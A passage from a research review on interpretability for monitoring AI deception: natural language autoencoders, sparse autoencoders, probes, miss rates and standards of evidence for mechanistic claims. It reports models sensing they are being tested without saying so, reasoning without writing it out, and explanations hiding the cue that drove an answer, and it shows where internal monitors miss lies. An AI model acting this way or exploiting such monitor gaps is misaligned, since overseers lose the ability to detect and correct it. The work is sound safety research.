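where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. As with an SAE, the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and no part of it checks whether the description is true. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries of text, and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point.

NLA descriptions can mention things nobody thought to look for. Anthropic used NLAs to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and some descriptions indicated that the model thought it was being tested when it hadn't said so. The researchers can't check such a belief directly, but they showed that descriptions mentioned testing more often on test transcripts than on real use, and less often after they rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

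The researchers also checked one description by intervening. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet about a carrot, the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. About half the time, the model no longer ended the poem with "rabbit", and usually wrote "mouse" or "house" instead.

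NLAs make mistakes in both directions. They can *confabulate*, or state false details, such as naming a king whom a text about a dynasty never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Claims about a model's thoughts are harder to check than claims about the text, so *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls a strange description "implausible" instead of false. A description that mentions dogs is probably wrong if the text is a recipe, but nobody can rule out that the model's computation involved dogs.

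An NLA may fail to mention deception for reasons other than the concept's absence. The NLAs in the study explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, so the remaining 20% to 40% could contain concepts that the descriptions leave out. The verbalizer also gets little reward for mentioning a concept that accounts for little of the variance. If deception accounts for 0.5%, leaving it out reduces the variance explained by at most half a percentage point.

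The verbalizer may also not need to name the concept. A description such as "the Fascist Leader is about to claim to be a Liberal" would let the reconstructor infer the lie without the word "deception". This resembles absorption in an SAE. Searching the descriptions for "deception" would miss the lie, although a person reading them would probably notice it.

Finally, each description is a random sample, so a single omission is weak evidence. If a concept appears in 20% of the verbalizer's descriptions of an activation, ten independent descriptions will all omit it about 11% of the time. Reading more samples helps with this kind of omission, but not with a concept that never appears in the descriptions. Researchers can measure the miss rate only when they know what the model represents, which they usually don't for unspoken beliefs.

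### Why internal monitors matter more now

Until recently, developers could rely heavily on reading what a model wrote before it acted. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team expects this to work less well. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team has shifted much of its effort from explaining networks completely to monitoring models for misaligned thoughts they don't express and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

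As a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, the lies that internal monitors miss matter more. Suppose a reasoning monitor catches 90% of lies, an internal monitor catches 70%, and their misses are independent. Then 3% of lies escape both. If the reasoning monitor catches only 50%, 15% escape both, even though the internal monitor is unchanged.

### Finding unknown concepts and detecting known ones

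Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting known ones. Misses do little harm in discovery, because the researcher tests each hypothesis by other means, but they are the most serious errors when someone takes a detector's silence to mean that the concept is absent.

NLAs have been useful for this kind of exploration. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed from the NLA descriptions that the model seemed fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses into English. They could confirm the cause by inspecting the data, so their conclusion didn't depend on the descriptions being complete.

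A researcher studying a known concept already has examples of it, and can use them to train a probe, choose its cutoff and count its errors. The probe adds little computation, because it reuses activations the model already computes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published designs for production-ready probes in January 2026, and combining probes with larger classifiers reduced computation and the error rate.

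A known error rate makes it possible to interpret silence, but only on the kinds of input for which someone has measured that rate. If a probe catches all of 300 known lies, its miss rate on lies of that kind is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Testing it on 3,000 more lies of the same kind would tighten that limit but would not show how well it detects untested kinds. The Gemma probe that caught 93% of one kind of lie and 22% of another averaged 45% over the four test sets, which describes none of them well.

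Developers can roughly estimate how well a probe would detect a new kind of lie by leaving each known kind out of training in turn and testing the probe on it. If an SAE or NLA reveals a new form of deception, developers can use examples of it as another test set. Until someone has found a form of deception and tested the probe on it, the probe's miss rate for that form is unmeasured, and its silence gives little reason to rule that form out.

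## What evidence a claim about a mechanism should need

Labelled lies are enough to test a probe as a lie detector, but they don't show how a model comes to lie. Researchers have proposed several standards for claims about mechanisms. An early one, from Leavitt and Morcos (2020), is that interpretability research should produce hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) recounts Leavitt and Morcos's complaint that attention heatmaps and pictures of components often build intuition without making a testable claim. The claim "this feature is related to deception" has the same weakness, because hardly any result could contradict it. A more testable version is "this feature fires on at least 95% of lies about the speaker's identity", which a hundred examples could be enough to disprove.

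Lee and colleagues want to use interpretability to evaluate models, for example by finding faulty reasoning behind an acceptable answer. They argue that this requires explanations that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In their main example, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires a gender that the English doesn't give, and it writes "el doctor". Suppose researchers find a neuron that causes the model to use the masculine form. If every doctor in their data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could be detecting either doctors or men, and both explanations would pass every test on that data. Only a doctor detector would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Researchers can tell the two apart by testing the neuron on a sentence about a female doctor, because if it stays silent, it isn't a doctor detector.

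*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud) adds a safeguard against adjusting a claim to fit the results. Researchers register a prediction before generating the test data, then test it blind on models they did not use to develop the explanation.

### Validation and identification

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) borrows a distinction from econometrics. *Validation* shows that an intervention had the expected effect. *Identification* is the argument that, under stated assumptions, the effect points to one particular mechanism.

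Suppose ablating a feature cuts a model's rate of lying in a game from 60% to 30%. This shows that the feature affects lying, but not that it is a deception feature, because a feature that helps the model play any assigned role could have the same effect. A researcher who calls it a deception feature is assuming that it does nothing else that matters in the game. The researcher can test this by ablating the feature when the model plays honest characters. If the model plays them worse, the assumption is false.

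Each method has assumptions of this kind. Patching assumes that the patch doesn't act through a normally dormant pathway, a problem Makelov and colleagues demonstrated. Claims about SAE latents assume that the dictionary divides information as the model does. Lin and Liu cite evidence against this from Leask and others, who found that about a third of the latents in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. A claim based on a latent's silence would also have to assume that the SAE has a latent for the concept and is applied to the right layer, and that no narrower latent has absorbed the concept.

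Lin and Liu audited ten papers to see whether researchers state such assumptions. None had a dedicated section, although six discussed some assumptions. Five treated a validation result as causal support without separating it from identification, and three partly did so. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again recorded no dedicated sections, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details. They couldn't have seen a section in the body of a paper, so the second audit adds almost nothing on this point. The first audit is better evidence, although one person coded it and the papers were not a random sample.

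Lin and Liu recommend that authors say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

### Controls that lack the concept

Comparing a feature with a random direction is a common control, but it can be too weak. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied whether models use the real cause of an answer when they explain that answer. Each multiple-choice question included a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Three of the four models tested attributed their answer to the cue in at most 1.8% of explanations, but they could have been using the cue without mentioning it.

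In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that predicted which option the expert had named, with an R² of 0.95. Intervening on this direction while the model explained its answer had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matching geometry. The result held for all three random seeds. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels saying which option the expert had named and fitted another direction by the same procedure. This direction carried no information about the cue, but it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The quantity that matters is the excess:

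specificity = (effect of the concept's direction) − (effect of the control direction)

Here the excess was 24% to 39% of the original effect, too small to pass the test Eftekharizadeh had fixed in advance. The claim would have passed if it had been tested only against the random direction. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the interventions compared there differed in size, which may explain the result.

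To Eftekharizadeh, a failed control shows only that the claim is "not established". The model might still use the cue through another layer, another group of components or a nonlinear code.

### Random directions and untrained networks

Baselines can also test the scores used to judge features. The BERT study found that random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, and Heap and colleagues extended the comparison to whole randomised networks. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, labels for the random copies did about as well in fuzzing tests as labels for the trained model, though the gap was wider in small models. To check the test itself, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, and the label scores fell to near chance.

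Latents in the random networks tended to fire on one token or a few, and a random network still passes on information about which token it received. So a label such as "the word 'river'" can be accurate without describing anything the network has learned. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the label scores did not reflect this difference.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and restricted what the SAE could learn. One baseline froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder weights at theirs. A third let the decoder directions change but kept their cosine similarity with their starting values at 0.8 or higher.

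| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third baseline is less random than it sounds, because a direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value and still have one of 0.6 with a perpendicular direction. Almost any concept's direction is nearly perpendicular to a random start in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, so these latents could learn a good deal. The results are therefore a stronger argument against relying on the scores than against SAEs themselves.

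Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were far more common than others, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found most of the features. The results also support the prediction from Michaud and colleagues' simplest model that rare concepts are the most likely to have no latent.

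### Chance findings among thousands of latents

If a researcher tests 32,768 latents for a link with sentiment at the usual 5% significance level, about 1,640 will pass by chance even if none has a link. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this by controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of selected latents that have no real link.

The method gives each latent a *knockoff*, an artificial variable that has the same pattern of correlations with the other latents but is generated without looking at the sentiment labels. A classifier learns to predict sentiment from the latents and knockoffs together, and each latent gets the score

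W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|

A latent with no link to sentiment is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive scores are due to chance. For a target rate of 10%, the method selects latents with W of at least t, where t is the smallest cutoff for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

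Enkhbayar applied this to 512 latents from Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and selected 129 of the latents. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had equally large negative scores.

The method Enkhbayar uses limits false discoveries but not misses, so it can easily fail to select a latent with a weak but real link to sentiment. Enkhbayar's conclusion that the remaining 75% of latents carry no signal about sentiment therefore doesn't follow. Treating an unselected latent as irrelevant is much like treating a concept as absent because a feature is silent.

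The guarantee also depends on knockoffs that imitate the latents well. Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a bell-shaped distribution, but many SAE latents are zero on most tokens. Enkhbayar also tested only the 512 latents with the highest average activation, which would exclude most latents for rare concepts such as deception. When the knockoff method selects a latent, this shows only that the latent is associated with the label, not that the model uses it.

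### Agreement across training seeds

A *seed* determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Two SAEs trained on the same activations with different seeds can learn different latents. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Paulo and Belrose measured agreement between two such SAEs by pairing their latents to maximise total cosine similarity. The survey recommends separating findings that hold across all seeds from those specific to one.

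SAEs may have found something stable even when agreement between their latents is low. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that individual latents can change from seed to seed while the subspaces they occupy stay much the same. Suppose one SAE has latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has latents along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. No latent in the first has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any in the second, but both pairs span the same plane.

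On the activation (1, 0), the second latent of the first SAE is silent, while both latents of the second SAE are active at 0.71. The model's state is the same in both cases, so whether a latent is silent depends partly on which dictionary the researcher trained. Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds would reveal this dependence, but not a gap that all the SAEs share. Absorption may often be such a gap, because the training loss rewards it whatever the seed.

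### Held-out data and hard negatives

Even a stable feature needs testing on inputs that weren't used to find or label it. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* proposes "unit tests" for claims about circuits and features. These tests require the effect to survive irrelevant rewording, disappear on *matched negatives* (inputs that resemble the real cases but lack the concept), do little damage to other tasks, and beat simple alternatives given the same budget.

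For a deception feature, matched negatives could include fiction, sarcasm and honest statements by a player with a secret role. These are harder to tell from deception than random text is, and a feature that fires on them provides weaker evidence both when it fires and when it is silent. The earlier feature has a sensitivity of 60%, and on random text its silence multiplies the odds of the concept by 0.40. If it also fires on 40% of sarcastic passages, it is silent on only 60% of them. When the alternative to a lie is sarcasm, its silence therefore multiplies the odds of a lie by 0.4/0.6, or 0.67.

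A researcher also needs hard positives, such as lies without any of the usual vocabulary of lying, because hard negatives can't reveal misses. The source of the examples matters too. Lee and colleagues describe a refusal feature, from work by Kissane and others, that came from an SAE trained on chat data and failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

### Grading the evidence

Mechanistic Validity is an online framework that combines many of these requirements. Its main pages name no author, and the text dates from May 2026. It grades claims on five kinds of validity, with criteria adapted from philosophy of science, neuroscience, pharmacology, measurement theory and interpretability. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* sets out five levels:

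| Verdict | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A testable claim and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Ablation changes the behaviour more than a random control of the same size does |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is also sufficient and specific, and the result replicates |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree |
| Validated | The account is complete within a stated scope and has made a successful new prediction |

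Under the framework, a claim's grade depends on its weakest kind of evidence. An explanation of how a small network does modular addition gets the top grade. The framework also has verdicts for claims the evidence contradicts and for cases where several explanations fit equally well.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* places SAE features as a class between "Proposed" and "Causally suggestive", mainly because different training runs produce different dictionaries and researchers rarely check latents against another method or rule out other labels. The grade seems fair for a typical latent, but the case study understates the existing evidence. For example, it describes the side effects of intervening on features as unmeasured, although Anthropic measured them for 29 features in 2024.

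The case study also calls it circular to check whether a "deception" feature fires on deceptive text, because the feature's activations defined it. This is a mistake unless the texts come from the feature's own activating examples. If someone chooses deceptive texts without looking at the feature, the feature can fail the test. The mistake matters for silent features because such a test is the only direct way to count misses. None of the requirements for the first four grades includes such a count, so a "deception" feature could in principle reach "Triangulated" while missing most lies.

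Agreement between methods doesn't guarantee a complete explanation either. Induction heads are the framework's strongest candidate for "Triangulated", but the standard explanation of them recovered only 35% of the loss in Redwood Research's causal scrubbing test.

### Five claims and what they need

These standards are easier to apply when each claim has its own test:

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What would refute it | Common substitute that falls short |
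|---|---|---|---|
| The feature fires on X | High precision on new examples from the whole range of activation strengths, including hard negatives | It often fires on similar inputs that lack X | A clear pattern in the strongest examples |
| Silence means X is absent | A low miss rate on inputs known to contain X, chosen without looking at the feature and typical of the intended use | It misses X more often than that use allows | A good label score, or a high negative predictive value for a rare concept |
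| The model needs the feature | Removing it harms the behaviour more than matched controls do and more than it harms other tasks, and the behaviour doesn't occur without it | The behaviour occurs while the feature is silent or removed | An accurate probe |
| The feature is enough to produce the behaviour | Adding it at a normal strength produces the behaviour on new prompts in the stated setting, and control directions don't | It works only at extreme strengths, or a scrambled-label direction works as well | One striking example of steering |
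| This is the mechanism | An account of what each part does and how the parts interact, with tests of what the account omits and of rival accounts | A prediction fails, or the behaviour arises by a route the account excludes | A high score for a circuit on the data used to find it |

The claims in these rows don't build on one another. A feature can be an excellent detector without affecting the model's output, so the second claim can be true while the third and fourth are false.

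For the third claim, *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests reporting *coverage*, the share of relevant inputs on which intervening on a component has at least some minimum effect. If a latent is silent on 40% of a model's lies, zero-ablating it has no effect on them, so coverage can't exceed 60%. The survey also defines *specificity* as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on all behaviours tested. This score depends on how many other behaviours the researcher includes. If an ablation lowers performance by 20 points on the target behaviour and by 2 points on each of the others, specificity is 20/24, or 0.83, with two other behaviours and 20/40, or 0.50, with ten.

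Experiments are easily matched to the wrong claim. Mechanistic Validity describes a version of activation patching that restores a component in a run on a corrupted input. This tests whether the component is sufficient in that run, but the paper treats it as evidence that the component is necessary. In the earlier OR example, a component would pass this test without being necessary.

The fifth claim requires evidence about how the parts depend on each other, and Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neurons in both halves of part of its motor cortex show preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Together, the results suggested that each half can maintain the plan and restore the other, which neither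 experiment could have shown alone. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues formalise a similar demand as axioms that require a description to approximate the network's computation part by part.

### The case against strict standards

Meeting all these requirements takes substantial resources, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* concedes that fully evaluating a method could require too many in large studies. If researchers had to prove a mechanism before publishing, they might never report an odd pattern that would lead someone else to the right hypothesis. They can also satisfy formal requirements by copying a standard list of assumptions that nobody tests. Lin and Liu acknowledge this risk and want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones.

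Most of the proposals leave room for exploratory work. Lin and Liu's rules apply only to papers that make causal claims. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* says that most findings should receive a partial verdict and can still be published. Hu and colleagues expect a single study to address only some of their questions, and they reject a fixed checklist. Under any of these standards, a researcher can publish a latent with an interesting set of activating examples, as long as the paper doesn't present it as a reliable detector or as the cause of a behaviour.

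Another objection, which is right for many purposes, is that a useful tool doesn't need a proven mechanism. Linear probes can detect jailbreaks with little compute even though nobody has fully explained how models represent them. For such a tool, an error rate measured on realistic inputs is better evidence than a partial account of how it works. A developer who uses a feature this way needs only the evidence in the first two of the table's five rows.

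Knowing the mechanism is more valuable when the inputs differ from those tested. Suppose a monitor reads neurons in one expert of a mixture-of-experts model, and its developers know that the router sends computer code to other experts. They can predict, without collecting any examples, that the monitor will miss deception in code.
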